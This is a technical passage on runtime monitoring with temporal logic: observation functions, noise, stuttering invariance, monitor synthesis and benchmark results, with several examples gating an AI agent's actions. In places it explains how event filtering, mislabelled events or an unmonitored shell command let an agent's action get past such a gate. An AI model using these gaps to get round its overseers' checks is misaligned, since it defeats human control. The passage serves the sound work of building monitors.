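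A monitor with an abstract view of the system reaches a definite verdict less often. It also needs an extra verdict, "undefined", for cases that no later event could settle from this view. Waiting for more events may resolve an "undecided" verdict, but someone has to improve the view to resolve an "undefined" one.

#### Noise in the record

Events can also get lost or garbled between the system and the monitor. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) formally defines four kinds of noise: repeating an event, losing one, swapping two adjacent events and replacing one event with another. A property is immune to a kind of noise if that noise never changes the verdict. Immunity is close to sufficiency, except that noise can turn one history into several different records.

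A single verdict can be reliable even when the property isn't immune. Suppose the rule is "never delete the production database" and some events are missing from the record. If a deletion appears in the record, it really happened, so a verdict of "violated" is trustworthy. A verdict of "undecided" isn't, because a deletion may be among the missing events.

The noise must have some limit. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if loss, repetition and replacement can each happen any number of times, any non-empty trace can turn into any other. A recorded trace would then give the monitor almost no information about the run.

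### When filtering changes what a formula means

An observation function can keep every relevant event and still change the verdict, because some formulas depend on how many steps lie between events. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a rule that a red light should follow a green one. If "follow" means "at the next step", the traces "green, green, red" and "green, pedestrian button, red" both break the rule.

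The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose it has to log each deletion:

*always (delete implies next log)*

The trace `delete`, `log` satisfies this rule. If the agent reads a file between the two events and the instrumentation records it, the trace becomes `delete`, `read`, `log` and the monitor reports a violation. If an engineer filters out `read` events, the monitor no longer reports the violation, even though the agent behaved the same way.

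Limits that count steps have a similar weakness. In Ferrando's incident-response example, a fix needs an approval no more than six steps old. The monitor counts one step when the agent requests a tool call and another when the call succeeds. If the agent requests a fix seven steps after the approval, the monitor should refuse it. But if two of the steps in between are diagnostic events and someone filters them out, the approval appears to be five steps old and the monitor allows the fix. Filtering therefore lets the six-step limit cover a longer stretch of the agent's activity.

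### Formulas that ignore repeated states

Lamport's solution to the problem with "next" is to use formulas that don't depend on how often a state repeats. The idea first appeared in *What Good Is Temporal Logic?* (1983). *Verification and Specification of Concurrent Programs* (Lamport, 1993) defines a formula as invariant under stuttering if adding or removing finite repetitions of states in a trace never changes whether the formula is true.

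Lamport explains this with a clock that shows hours and minutes, so its states might be 11:23, 11:24, 11:25. A clock that also shows seconds should meet the same specification, but if we ignore its seconds display, we see 11:23 many times in a row before 11:24. A specification that requires the minutes to change at every step would reject this clock, while one that is invariant under stuttering accepts it.

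In *Stuttering Steps*, Lamport (2018) compares a trace to the frames of a video. A faster camera captures the same state on more frames, but the result is still a valid video of the same system. Similarly, if an agent framework starts recording more detail after an update, the rules for the agent shouldn't need rewriting.

The easiest way to get this protection is to avoid "next". *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) cites Peled and Wilke's proof that a future-time LTL property is stutter-invariant exactly when a formula without "next" can express it.

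*Events in Linear-Time Properties* points out that a formula containing "next" may still be invariant under stuttering, meaning that repeating states does not affect whether it holds. For example, *eventually (not approved and next approved)* describes a change from unapproved to approved, which repeating states can neither create nor remove. Such formulas are hard to recognise in general, because deciding whether an LTL formula has this property is PSPACE-complete, as *Events in Property Patterns* notes.

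For the deletion rule, an engineer could require a log entry before the end of the session instead of at the next step:

*always (end implies not (not log since delete))*

The part in brackets is true if the agent has deleted something and not logged it since. Extra `read` events no longer matter. The new rule also drops the requirement for an immediate log entry, which the author may never have intended.

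Stuttering invariance has limits when a trace consists of events rather than states. An irrelevant event may reach the monitor as an empty step, which doesn't repeat the step before it. Even a simple formula such as *always green* fails at an empty step. One solution is to record facts, such as "the light is green", that stay true until something changes them. An irrelevant event then changes none of these facts, so it counts as a repeated state.

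Rules that count events are another difficulty. If an agent may apply at most two fixes, a third `remediate` event violates the rule, so the rule can't ignore repeated events. Instead of counting events, the engineer can record a fact such as "a fix is in progress" and count how often it changes from false to true.

Invariance under stuttering also doesn't help if the record leaves out an important state. In Lamport's video analogy, every state the system reaches must appear in at least one frame. It doesn't help with a six-step limit on an approval's age either, because every repeated step makes the approval look older. If the requirement is about elapsed time, the monitor should use timestamps. Kekatos and colleagues test a timestamp-based rule that reports the third command to a device within six hours. Filtering out unrelated events doesn't affect this rule.

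### Hand-written monitors have an abstract view too

It may seem that an engineer can avoid these problems by writing the monitor in Python and giving it the raw tool calls. But the code still has to pick out what matters:

```python
if call.tool == "send_email" and not call.to.endswith("@ourfirm.example"):
    sent_outside = True
```

The observation function in this line reads only the tool's name and the main recipient. If the agent emails a colleague and copies in an outsider, the monitor can't distinguish that email from one sent to the colleague alone, although the company's rule treats the two differently.

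Ferrando's condition applies to this monitor as it does to one generated from a formula. The proof doesn't depend on how b̂ is written, and Ferrando's definition of a monitor explicitly allows both kinds.

A declarative language doesn't supply the mapping either. For the incident-response agent, Ferrando had to list 17 fields for the temporal monitor to receive and four to withhold. The abstraction took another 57 lines of code, with a 15-line helper to classify reports. These counts include comments and blank lines, but the mapping is still much longer than the formula. The software checks that the configuration has a valid structure but can't check that the view is sufficient, so a person has to judge sufficiency for each property and again after any change to the filters.

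Keeping the mapping separate lets several rules share it and lets the temporal monitor work without access to raw reports or credentials. Engineers can also test the mapping by removing fields from recorded agent traces, as Kekatos and colleagues do. A Python monitor that mixes the mapping with the rule is harder to test this way, though it can start using another field of the tool call with a one-line change. If the instrumentation never recorded the copied-in recipients, it has to be changed before either kind of monitor can catch that email.

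## How a formula is turned into a running monitor

A tool that turns a formula into a monitor has to supply the checking procedure that the formula leaves out. The incident-response agent gives a small example to start with. In Ferrando's version of its rule, a fix needs an approval at most six steps old and a checkpoint at most three steps old:

*remediate implies (once within 6 steps approved and once within 3 steps checkpoint)*

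"Once within 6 steps p" means that p holds now or held at one of the previous six steps. The formula works as a gate because it has no "always" in front. Ferrando picked the two limits for testing and didn't take them from real incident-response requirements.

### Two windows become two counters

The monitor can check the formula by storing two numbers, without searching the last seven steps at every request as a literal reading would require. The first number, *a*, is the age of the latest approval. The monitor can ignore earlier approvals, because if the latest is too old, they are too. It stops counting at 7, which stands for "expired or never given", because the exact age of an expired approval doesn't matter. The second number, *c*, tracks the age of the latest checkpoint in the same way and stops at 4.

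```python
a, c = 7, 4
for event in trace:
    a = 0 if event == "approved" else min(a + 1, 7)
    c = 0 if event == "checkpoint" else min(c + 1, 4)
    if event == "remediate":
        print("permit" if a <= 6 and c <= 3 else "refuse")
```

| Step | Event | *a* | *c* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `approved` | 0 | 4 | – |
| 2 | `diagnose` | 1 | 4 | – |
| 3 | `checkpoint` | 2 | 0 | – |
| 4 | `diagnose` | 3 | 1 | – |
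| 5 | `remediate` | 4 | 2 | permit |
| 6 | `diagnose` | 5 | 3 | – |
| 7 | `remediate` | 6 | 4 | refuse |
| 8 | `checkpoint` | 7 | 0 | – |
| 9 | `remediate` | 7 | 1 | refuse |

The monitor rejects the request at step 7 because the checkpoint is four steps old. The agent makes a new checkpoint, but the approval has expired by step 9.

Since *a* has eight possible values and *c* has five, a state machine that lists every combination needs up to 8 × 5 = 40 states. Some of these behave alike and can be merged. For example, an approval that is six steps old will have expired by the next step, so the machine can already treat it as expired. If no step records two facts at once, merging all such states leaves 23. As windows get longer, the full list of combinations grows much faster than the counters. With two windows of 1,000 steps, the counters fit in 20 bits, while the list has more than a million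 entries.

A monitor sometimes needs more than one counter per window. Suppose the security team adds a cooling-off period, so that an approval counts only when it is between two and six steps old. The agent receives approvals at steps 1 and 5 and requests a fix at step 6. The approval from step 5 is too recent, but the one from step 1 is still valid, so the monitor has to store both.

*Multi-Property Temporal Logic Monitoring* (Demir and Ulus, 2026) describes a general solution in which the monitor stores the stretches of time during which a condition will be true. The approval at step 1 covers steps 3 to 7 and the one at step 5 covers steps 7 to 11, so the monitor merges them into one stretch from 3 to 11. A window that reaches back *b* steps needs at most about *b*/2 separate stretches. This limit depends on the formula, not on the length of the trace, so a tool can reserve all the memory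 before the run begins.

### Formulas about the past

Operators without a time limit need only one stored bit each, because their value at one step follows from the current event and their value at the step before:

- "once p" is true now if p is true now or "once p" was true at the previous step.
- "p since q" is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and "p since q" was true at the previous step.

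*First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs* (Havelund, Peled and Ulus) builds DejaVu's monitors on these two equations. The monitor keeps two arrays, `pre` for the previous step and `now` for the current one, each with an entry for every subformula. When an event arrives, the monitor copies `now` into `pre` and recalculates `now`, from the smallest subformulas up to the whole formula.

Here is the calculation for the rule that an engineer can withdraw an approval, *remediate implies (not revoked since approved)*:

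| Step | Event | not revoked | not revoked since approved | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `approved` | true | true | true |
| 2 | `remediate` | true | true | true |
| 3 | `revoked` | false | false | true |
| 4 | `remediate` | true | false | **false** |

Nobody revokes anything at step 4, but the "since" entry was false at step 3, and only a new approval can make it true again.

Monitoring a formula with *n* subformulas takes 2*n* bits of memory and about *n* simple operations per event, regardless of the trace's length. For a fix with ten preconditions, the monitor stores one "once" bit per precondition, whereas the state machine needed 1,025 states.

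If an operator, a security team and a customer all write rules about approvals, their formulas will share parts. Demir and Ulus's tool, LoomRV, evaluates each shared part once per step. For two rules that both contain "p and q", this reduces eight subformulas to five.

### Formulas about the future

The value of "eventually report" depends on events that haven't happened yet, so no equation over past steps can produce it. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* defines the verdict after a finite trace by considering every infinite continuation of it. The verdict is "satisfied" if all continuations satisfy the formula, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise.

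No program can try infinitely many continuations one at a time, so Bauer and colleagues turn the question into a search of a finite graph:

1. Take the formula φ and its negation, not φ.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton. This is a state machine for infinite traces, which may have several possible next states. It accepts a trace if some path through the machine visits an accepting state infinitely often.
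3. For every state, check whether the automaton accepts any infinite trace from there. A state with no such trace is a dead end.
4. Reuse each automaton as a machine for finite traces that accepts in every state except the dead ends. The machine for φ now accepts exactly those finite traces that still have a continuation satisfying φ.
5. Make both machines deterministic.
6. Run them side by side. If the machine for φ rejects, the verdict is "violated". If the machine for not φ rejects, it is "satisfied". If both accept, it is "undecided". Finally, merge states that behave alike.

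When φ is *not remediate until approved*, both machines accept after `diagnose`. If `remediate` comes first, the machine for φ has no transition, and if `approved` comes first, the machine for not φ has none. Merging the machines leaves three states, the same `waiting`, `violated` and `cleared` as in the hand-written approval machine. The formula also requires an approval to arrive eventually, which the original rule didn't. The monitor is still the same because no finite trace can rule out a later approval.

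The search for dead ends in step 3 lets the monitor detect a violation before any single rule has failed. Suppose a customer requires that the agent eventually send a report, and the security team forbids all reports once the agent has read a secret:

*(eventually report) and always (secret implies always not report)*

If the agent reads a secret before sending any report, the two demands can no longer both be met, and the monitor reports a violation at once. Two separate monitors would both return "undecided" then. Combining their results wouldn't reveal the violation, because two undecided rules can often still both be met. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) illustrates the same difficulty with "or". Before the first event, "eventually a or eventually not a" is already certain to hold, although both halves are undecided.

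#### The size of the automaton

Looking ahead in this way can make the monitor very large. Step 2 can make the automaton exponentially larger than the formula, and step 5 can cause a second exponential increase. For a formula of length *n*, the monitor can have on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, and this expression exceeds four billion at *n* = 5. No other construction avoids this growth in general, because some formulas have no small deterministic monitor.

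Bauer and colleagues checked how often the problem arises in a public collection of specifications from real projects, which contained 97 usable LTL formulas. Of these, 54 gave monitors that could reach a definite verdict, and those monitors had about as many states as their formulas had symbols and operators. Most practical rules of this kind are apparently far from the worst case. When a formula comes close to it, the monitor can skip step 5 and track all the states that the nondeterministic machines might be in, but this takes more work per event.

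### Rewriting the formula after each event

Formula progression needs no automaton. After each event, the monitor rewrites the formula into whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. The main rules are short:

- A fact becomes true or false, depending on the event.
- "Next p" becomes p.
- "Always p" becomes (p rewritten) and always p.
- "Eventually p" becomes (p rewritten) or eventually p.
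- "p until q" becomes (q rewritten) or ((p rewritten) and p until q).

Here is the logging rule *always (delete implies next log)*, abbreviated as φ:

| Step | Event | What the rest of the trace must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read` | φ |
| 2 | `delete` | log and φ |
| 3 | `log` | φ |
| 4 | `delete` | log and φ |
| 5 | `read` | false |

At step 5, "log" becomes false, which makes the whole formula false.

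The table leaves out the simplification after each step. Without this simplification, the formula can double in size with every event. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with suitable simplification, only finitely many different formulas can occur. Each one corresponds to a state of the deterministic automaton. Progression therefore explores the same automaton but visits only the states the current trace reaches.

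Simplification also determines which verdicts the monitor can reach. Amjad and colleagues proved that progression always agrees with the three-valued verdicts if the simplifier recognises every formula that is certainly true or certainly false. A weaker simplifier never causes a wrong definite verdict, but the right one may come late or not at all. For example, *always (p or eventually false)* means the same as *always p*. When *p* fails, simple rewriting leaves *eventually false*, which turns into itself at every later step, so the monitor reports "undecided" forever even though the violation has already happened. Recognising all such cases takes a lot of computation, so a tool builder has to choose between a faster monitor and one that misses fewer verdicts.

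#### Which method copes better

Winkler and colleagues compared the two methods on rules for finite traces. One set of tests combined 1,744 formulas from a 2025 competition with generated traces. The other used rules that a program had extracted from business process logs. These rules tend to be long because each joins many small constraints. Each pair of formula and trace had a time limit of 180 seconds.

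On the business rules, the automaton method finished 2,621 of 3,637 cases and progression finished 3,535. Over both sets, progression finished 18% more cases than the automaton method. Where both finished, the automaton method was about twice as fast. Almost all of its failures happened while it was building the automaton.

The time limit penalizes automata more than many deployments would, because a company that applies one rule to thousands of agent runs can build the automaton once, overnight if necessary, and then needs less computation for each step. Progression suits rules that are new, very large or specific to one task. Winkler and colleagues also ran both methods together, starting with progression and switching to the automaton once it was ready, and solved about 30% more cases than with automata alone.

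Some rules use arithmetic to compare numbers from neighbouring steps, such as "the balance rises at every step until it reaches 10". No algorithm can give the exact verdict for all rules of this kind. On 36 test cases with arithmetic, progression finished 32 and the automaton method finished 19. Progression was also faster in every case that both completed, because it only has to handle the numbers that occurred, while the automaton has to cover every number that could occur.

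### Rules that no finite trace can settle

Of the 97 formulas that Bauer and colleagues tested, 43 produced a monitor with a single state that always answers "undecided" (a later passage of the paper gives 44). A typical rule of this type is "every request is eventually answered":

*always (request implies eventually answer)*

Any finite trace can be extended so that every request gets an answer and the formula holds, or so that requests continue forever without an answer and the formula fails. Because both continuations are always possible, the verdict never changes, even if the agent has left a customer's request unanswered for a year.

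Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace "ugly" if no continuation can bring the monitor to a definite verdict, and call a property monitorable if it has no ugly traces. For the request rule, even the empty trace is ugly. For other rules, the trace becomes ugly only partway through a run. Consider "the agent's second action is a backup, or every request is eventually answered". The monitor returns "satisfied" if the second action is a backup. Otherwise, only the request rule is left and the monitor will never reach a verdict.

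People often assume that monitors can handle only rules of the form "something bad never happens", which computer scientists call safety properties. All of these are monitorable, including any formula with one "always" in front and only past-time operators inside. So are rules of the form "something good happens at least once". Bauer and colleagues show that some monitorable rules belong to neither group, such as

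*((p or q) until r) or always p*

The rule is satisfied when r occurs, provided p or q has held at every earlier step. If none of the three holds at some step before then, the rule is violated. While the verdict is open, the monitor can still reach one of these two outcomes.

An operator can usually rewrite an unmonitorable rule about response times. One way is to replace "eventually" with a deadline, as in "Every request is answered within ten steps." A request that goes unanswered for ten steps is then a definite violation, but the operator has to choose the number of steps. If every session ends with an `end` event, the rule can instead require that every request has been answered by then.

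Winkler and colleagues work with traces that end, and divide "undecided" into "currently satisfied" and "currently violated". A rule that every request must be answered is currently violated while a request is open. Every formula then gives useful information, but some verdicts are provisional. A gate that blocked the agent whenever a rule was currently violated could stop it from sending the answer that would satisfy the rule.

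### What a monitor stores when events carry data

So far each monitor has had a fixed amount of memory. That changes when the rule refers to particular incidents:

*for every incident i, always (remediate(i) implies once approved(i))*

With three incidents, there are eight possible sets of approved incidents. The monitor has to distinguish all eight, because any later request may depend on whether its incident is in the set. For *n* incidents, it needs at least *n* bits. If new incidents can keep appearing, no fixed amount of memory is enough, whether a tool generates the monitor or a programmer writes it.

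The wording of a rule can allow the monitor to discard stored data. If an approval lapses after 24 hours, the monitor can delete older ones, though a busy day may still fill the memory. A rule can also name an event after which the monitor no longer needs a record. In an example from Havelund and colleagues, a program may close a file only if it has opened it and not closed it since. Once the program closes the file, the file no longer satisfies the "since" part, so the monitor can remove it from the set it stores.

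The past-time algorithm also works for such rules, except that each subformula has a set of values instead of a single bit. For "once approved(i)", the monitor takes the set from the previous step and adds any incident approved at this step. "And" becomes the intersection of two sets and "or" becomes their union.

"Not" is harder. After one approval, the set of incidents without approval contains every possible identifier except one. MonPoly and DejaVu deal with this differently. As Havelund and colleagues describe it, one version of MonPoly stores finite tables and combines them with database operations, so it has to restrict the use of "not". It can handle "approved and not revoked", which only removes rows from a table, but not a bare "not revoked". (An older version represents infinite sets with regular expressions and has no such restriction.)

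DejaVu numbers values in the order they appear. With three bits, incidents A, B and C become 000, 001 and 010. DejaVu represents a set of values as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph that tests one bit at a time, ends in yes or no, and stores repeated parts once. If only A and C have approvals, the diagram checks that the first and last bits are 0 and skips the middle bit, which makes no difference.

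DejaVu negates a set by swapping its yes and no answers. The unused numbers then stand for all the values that haven't appeared yet. DejaVu can therefore determine that there are payees an agent has never paid, and whether a particular payee is one of them. At least one number must stay unused. If every number were assigned to a payee the agent had paid, DejaVu would wrongly conclude that no unpaid payee exists. Twenty bits provide about a million numbers, and Havelund and colleagues show how to add bits during a run.

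DejaVu numbers values in the order they arrive, not by size. The version Havelund and colleagues describe can therefore test whether two values are equal, but it cannot efficiently tell which is larger. MonPoly is better suited to a rule that the agent may not send a payment larger than the one a manager approved, because it supports arithmetic comparisons. It also supports time limits and some future-time operators. Neither representation is always more efficient. In Havelund and colleagues' tests, DejaVu was far faster on two rules about logins and files, but not on a rule about the order of items in a queue.

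### The cost of each event

A hand-written state machine is the baseline for comparing the generated monitors. When an event arrives, it only looks up the current state and the event in a table and moves to the next state.

| Monitor | Work before the run | Work per event | Memory during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written state machine | the author's | one lookup | current state and table |
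| Automaton from LTL | doubly exponential at worst | one lookup | current state and table |
| Progression | almost none | rewriting, simplifying and checking the formula | current formula, which can grow exponentially |
| Past-time algorithm | proportional to the formula | one operation per subformula | two bits per subformula, more for time windows |
| Past-time algorithm with data | proportional to the formula | one set operation per subformula | sets that can grow with the trace |

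An automaton built by a tool runs as fast as one written by hand. The past-time algorithm does somewhat more work because it recalculates every subformula even when the event is irrelevant, whereas a Python monitor can ignore `diagnose` after one comparison. LoomRV can check 30 rules in under a microsecond per step, so the difference hardly matters for an agent that waits seconds for a language model.

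A programmer who writes the monitor by hand has a bigger advantage when it has to track data. In Python, the programmer can store approved incidents in a hash table, where a lookup takes about the same time however many there are. The programmer may also know facts that aren't in the formula. If incident numbers never recur, for example, the monitor can delete an entry as soon as the incident closes. A general algorithm can't rely on such facts because it has to work for every formula in its language.

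### Whether the monitor matches its formula

The more work a tool does between the formula and the verdict, the more it matters that the tool does it correctly. Francalanza, Aceto and colleagues, in *A Foundation for Runtime Monitoring*, point out that people treat monitors as part of the trusted software, yet seldom define what a correct one must do. They list several possible requirements:

- Soundness: whenever the monitor reports a violation or satisfaction, the report is true.
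- Completeness: the monitor reports every violation or satisfaction.
- Passivity: the monitor doesn't interfere with the system.
- Determinism: the same events always lead to the same verdict.

A monitor that always answers "undecided" is sound, so soundness alone guarantees little. No monitor can be complete for the request rule, because no finite trace can show that the rule was violated. A gate is deliberately not passive, since it is meant to affect the system it monitors.

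Comparing two implementations can reveal errors. Ferrando ran Reelay against a separate Python evaluator on all 1,554 traces of one to four events, drawn from six kinds of event. The verdicts agreed at all 5,910 steps. None of these traces is long enough for an approval to expire, so Ferrando also tested 35 combinations of approval and checkpoint ages around the two limits. Reelay permitted a fix exactly when it should have. The tests could still have missed errors that occur only in longer or more unusual traces.

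For the two counters, a proof covers traces of every length.

*Proof.* The claim is that after every step, *a* equals the age of the latest approval, or 7 if that age is 7 or more or no approval has occurred. Before the first event there is no approval and *a* is 7, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds after some step. If the next event is an approval, its age is 0 and the program sets *a* to 0. If not, the age grows by one, and so does *a* unless it is already 7, in which case it rightly stays there. The claim therefore holds after every step, and *a* ≤ 6 exactly when an approval occurred within the last six steps. The same argument works for *c* with 4 in place of 7. ∎

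General monitoring algorithms need much longer proofs, which can also contain mistakes. Amjad and colleagues mention a published account of which properties are monitorable that others later showed to be false. They checked their own results, including the one about progression, with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Their theorem covers the method and assumes a perfect simplifier, so a tool that implements the method can still contain bugs.

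Two other projects bring the proof closer to the code that runs. VeriMon is a monitor for MFOTL with an algorithm verified in Isabelle/HOL. SMEDL is a language for describing monitors as state machines, and researchers used the proof assistant Coq to derive the running monitor from its SMEDL specification step by step and prove that the two agree. Executable specifications can also benefit from a correctness proof, because a compiler still has to translate the state machine into a program.

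Such proofs show that the monitor gives the verdicts its specification requires for the events it receives, but not that the specification is correct. Given the primer's faulty traffic-light formula, a verified monitor would return "satisfied" after the first green light, because the formula requires that verdict.

Proofs about the formula don't cover the event feed. Ferrando's proof that a gate prevents every forbidden effect assumes that every effect passes through the gate, that no other action can occur between the check and the effect, that the gate refuses every unsafe request, and that a refusal or a failure of the monitor stops the action. An agent that reaches a server through an unmonitored shell command violates the first assumption.

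A wrong label can cause the same failure. In another of Ferrando's experiments, the agent's rule also forbade reports that contain secrets, and a scripted agent made six unsafe requests. Reelay on its own let two of them through. One report went to a forbidden destination, which the formula didn't cover. The other contained a secret, but its event reached Reelay with the label for secrets set to false. Reelay evaluated the formula correctly both times. A second monitor, which read the destination and raw text of each report, stopped both.

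## Tools that combine both styles and their measured costs

Ferrando combined the two styles loosely, by letting a report go out only if a temporal formula and ordinary code both allowed it. Other tools connect formulas and code more closely, and the monitoring overhead of several has been measured.

### Code first, then a formula

A monitor has to update its stored data after every event, and a more expressive specification language usually makes each update require more computation. DejaVu's formulas can't add up payments or compare sizes, so TP-DejaVu, a 2024 extension, handles such calculations in a separate first phase. This operational phase does arithmetic and comparisons on the most recent events, then passes modified events to a second phase, where a first-order past-time formula relates events that may be any distance apart. Peled and Havelund describe a system in which the two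 parts can also exchange intermediate results during the run.

*Embedding Monitoring of First-Order Temporal Logic in a Programming Language* (2026) presents a follow-up tool, PyDejaVu, whose first phase is written in Python. The documentation on the package site, PyPI's *PyDejaVu*, includes a rule that limits how many characters a program may write to a file. With shorter names, the Python part looks like this:

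```python
remaining = {}

@event("open")
def open(F, f, mode, limit):
    if mode == "w":
        remaining[f] = limit
    return ["open", F, f, mode]

@event("write")
def write(f, text):
    ok = len(text) <= remaining.setdefault(f, 0)
    if ok:
        remaining[f] -= len(text)
    return ["write", f, ok]

@event("close")
def close(f):
    del remaining[f]
    return ["close", f]
```

Each function receives an event and returns the version that the formula will see. The text of a write disappears, and a true-or-false value replaces it. The formula then requires, for every file *f*:

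*always (not write(f, false) and (write(f, true) implies there is a folder F such that ((not close(f) since open(F, f, "w")) and (not delete(F) since create(F)))))*

No write may exceed the limit, and the file must be open for writing in a folder that still exists. In the example run, a program opens a file with a limit of five characters and writes "some text", which has nine. The Python code passes `write(f1, false)` to DejaVu, which reports a violation.

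The first phase is a labelling function with memory, so the formula is only as reliable as the Python code that supplies its input. In the example, if a program opens a file only for reading and then closes it, `del remaining[f]` raises an error because `open` never stored a limit for that file. Reading the formula would not reveal this bug.

### One framework, several languages

Monitoring-oriented programming (MOP), the approach behind the framework of Meredith and colleagues, lets users choose the specification language. Anyone can add a language by supplying a plugin that contains a synthesis algorithm for it. The framework handles instrumentation and sends each event to the right monitors.

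*A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) presents PyMOP, which brings this approach to Python. PyMOP accepts specifications written as state machines, extended regular expressions, past-time and future-time LTL, and context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets.

One of its specifications concerns a known security hole. A program calls `os.access` to check whether a user may open a file, and then opens it. In between, an attacker can replace the file. Shen and colleagues wrote the rule as a state machine, whose essential part is

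```
start    -- access -->  checked
checked  -- access -->  checked
checked  -- open   -->  violated
```

The same rule in LTL is *always (open implies not once access)*. Neither version mentions files, yet the rule should apply to each file separately. PyMOP handles this by splitting the trace into one slice per file and running a separate copy of the monitor on each slice. If the events are `access(B)`, `open(A)`, `access(B)`, `access(A)`, the slice for file A is `open`, `access` and the slice for file B is `access`, `access`. Neither copy reports a violation. A monitor that ignored the file names would raise a false alarm because `open(A)` comes after `access(B)`.

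Slicing lets a language without variables handle data. It adds overhead when a rule relates several kinds of object, such as a dictionary and an iterator over it, because PyMOP may need a separate monitor for each of many combinations. Slicing suits rules that hold "for every" combination much better than rules with "there is a folder F such that" in the middle.

PyMOP's file rule combines a state machine with Python code. One line of Python adds each checked file to a set, and another tests whether an opened file is in the set. Those two lines are nearly the whole rule, so the state machine adds little. An author who can use both styles may easily write the same requirement twice and then have to keep the two versions consistent.

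### Equations over streams

In a stream language, the author gives each quantity a name and an equation for its value at every step. Here is a spending limit in the style of LOLA, an early language of this kind:

```
input  int  payment
output int  total := total[-1, 0] + payment
output bool over  := total > 100
```

The expression `total[-1, 0]` is the value of `total` one step earlier, or 0 at the first step. If an agent pays 40, 30 and 50, `total` goes from 40 to 70 to 120, and `over` becomes true at the third payment. In plain LTL, even a limit on the number of payments needed one copy of the event for each payment.

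Stream equations are declarative in that their order doesn't matter and the author writes no loop. An equation may even refer to a later step, in which case the tool waits for it. But the equation for `total` is hardly different from the assignment `total = total + payment`. The approval rule looks similar:

```
output bool cleared := approved or cleared[-1, false]
```

DejaVu uses this equation internally for "once approved". Someone writing a stream specification therefore supplies the update rule, which is part of the checking procedure, and leaves the storage and order of evaluation to the tool.

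In LOLA, all streams advance together, one step at a time. The newer languages TeSSLa, RTLola and Striver let events occur at any moment, as *Synchronous and Asynchronous Stream Runtime Verification* (2021) describes. This suits systems whose parts report at different speeds and with different delays, which Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues study in *Runtime Verification of Non-synchronized Real-Time Event Streams*. Their monitors can also output integers and real numbers, so they can report how late a response was as well as whether it was late.

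An example in *TeSSLa* measures the latency between reading a brake sensor and activating the brakes. Annotations in the specification name the two function calls that the instrumentation must record. The specification therefore contains both the rule and part of its observation function, so a reviewer can compare them.

LogScope, which Klaus Havelund and others developed for analysing log files at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, combines both styles. An engineer can write a short pattern, for example that a success message with the same command number must follow each command, with no failure message. The tool translates the pattern into a state machine that carries data. When a pattern can't express the rule, the engineer can write the state machine directly. LogScope works offline, so it can't block anything, but it adds no delay beyond that of the system's existing logging.

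### The cost in 1,463 Python projects

Shen and colleagues tested PyMOP on 1,463 open-source projects with a total of 290,133 unit tests. They checked 73 specifications at once, 55 for Python itself and 18 for widely used libraries. To find these specifications, they searched documentation for words such as "must", "should" and "only", then decided by hand which sentences to formalise. The test runs produced about 18 million events and 5.7 million monitors.

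They compared four online algorithms for slicing. The simplest searches through every combination of objects seen so far whenever an event arrives. The most complex analyses each specification in advance, so that it can avoid creating monitors that could never report a violation. On the 1,437 projects where all four finished, the overheads, as multiples of the normal test time, were:

| Algorithm | Median overhead | Mean | Maximum | Projects where fastest |
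|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search all combinations | 9.1 | 34.0 | 5,500 | 5 |
| Look up combinations in an index | 6.6 | 17.2 | 879 | 141 |
| Index, and create monitors only at certain events | 6.6 | 16.7 | 880 | 295 |
| Analyse the specification to avoid useless monitors | 5.8 | 12.3 | 849 | 996 |

Despite these ratios, most developers would notice only short delays. Half of the projects had test suites that took 1.1 seconds or less without monitoring, and the median overhead of the most complex algorithm was about six seconds. In 59% of projects, the choice of algorithm made a difference of about two seconds or less. But on one project, the overhead reached 3.7 hours even with the most complex algorithm, which was the only one to finish on every project within the limits of four hours and 15 GB of memory.

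#### Generated monitors and hand-written checks

Shen and colleagues also ran PyMOP against DynaPyt and DyLin, two Python analysis tools for which users write the checks by hand. This comes closer than most benchmarks to pitting declarative against executable specifications. With 22 rules on 840 projects, the total times in seconds were:

| Tool | Instrumentation | Monitoring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
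| PyMOP | 590 | 8,430 | 9,020 |
| DynaPyt | 29,382 | 9,003 | 38,385 |
| DyLin | 29,369 | 6,848 | 36,217 |

PyMOP was about four times as fast overall, almost entirely because of faster instrumentation. It replaces functions with wrappers while the program runs, whereas the other two tools rewrite source code. Monitoring times were similar, even though PyMOP also monitored third-party libraries and Python itself, while the other two monitored only each project's own code. The generated monitors therefore show no obvious speed penalty, but the tools differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of specification style.

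Guan and Legunsen (2024) found that instrumentation takes longer than monitoring in most of the Java projects they studied. In PyMOP's totals, monitoring takes 14 times as long as instrumentation. An engineer who wants a faster monitor should therefore probably measure both before replacing a formula with hand-written code.

Instrumentation also greatly affected how many violations the monitors found. With the same specifications, PyMOP reported 742 violations using ordinary wrappers and 5,813 using an extension that can also wrap built-in functions written in C. Anyone who judged the specifications by the first result would have missed most of the behaviour that violated them.

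#### Correct verdicts on the wrong rules

Timing a monitor measures its overhead but not whether its rule describes what people want, so Shen and colleagues had to inspect 240 distinct violations by hand, which took about 200 person-hours. They judged 121 to be real bugs and 103 to be false alarms, and found 16 too hard to classify.

Some false alarms came from missing events, for example when a library accessed a file in a way that the monitor did not detect. Others came from rules that do not suit every program. One specification requires a program to seed its random number generator so that its results are reproducible, but some programs don't need reproducible results. Another requires a program to shut down a network socket before closing it, which custom sockets may not need. A monitor that reports these cases is applying the rules correctly, so a faster algorithm would not remove the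 false alarms.

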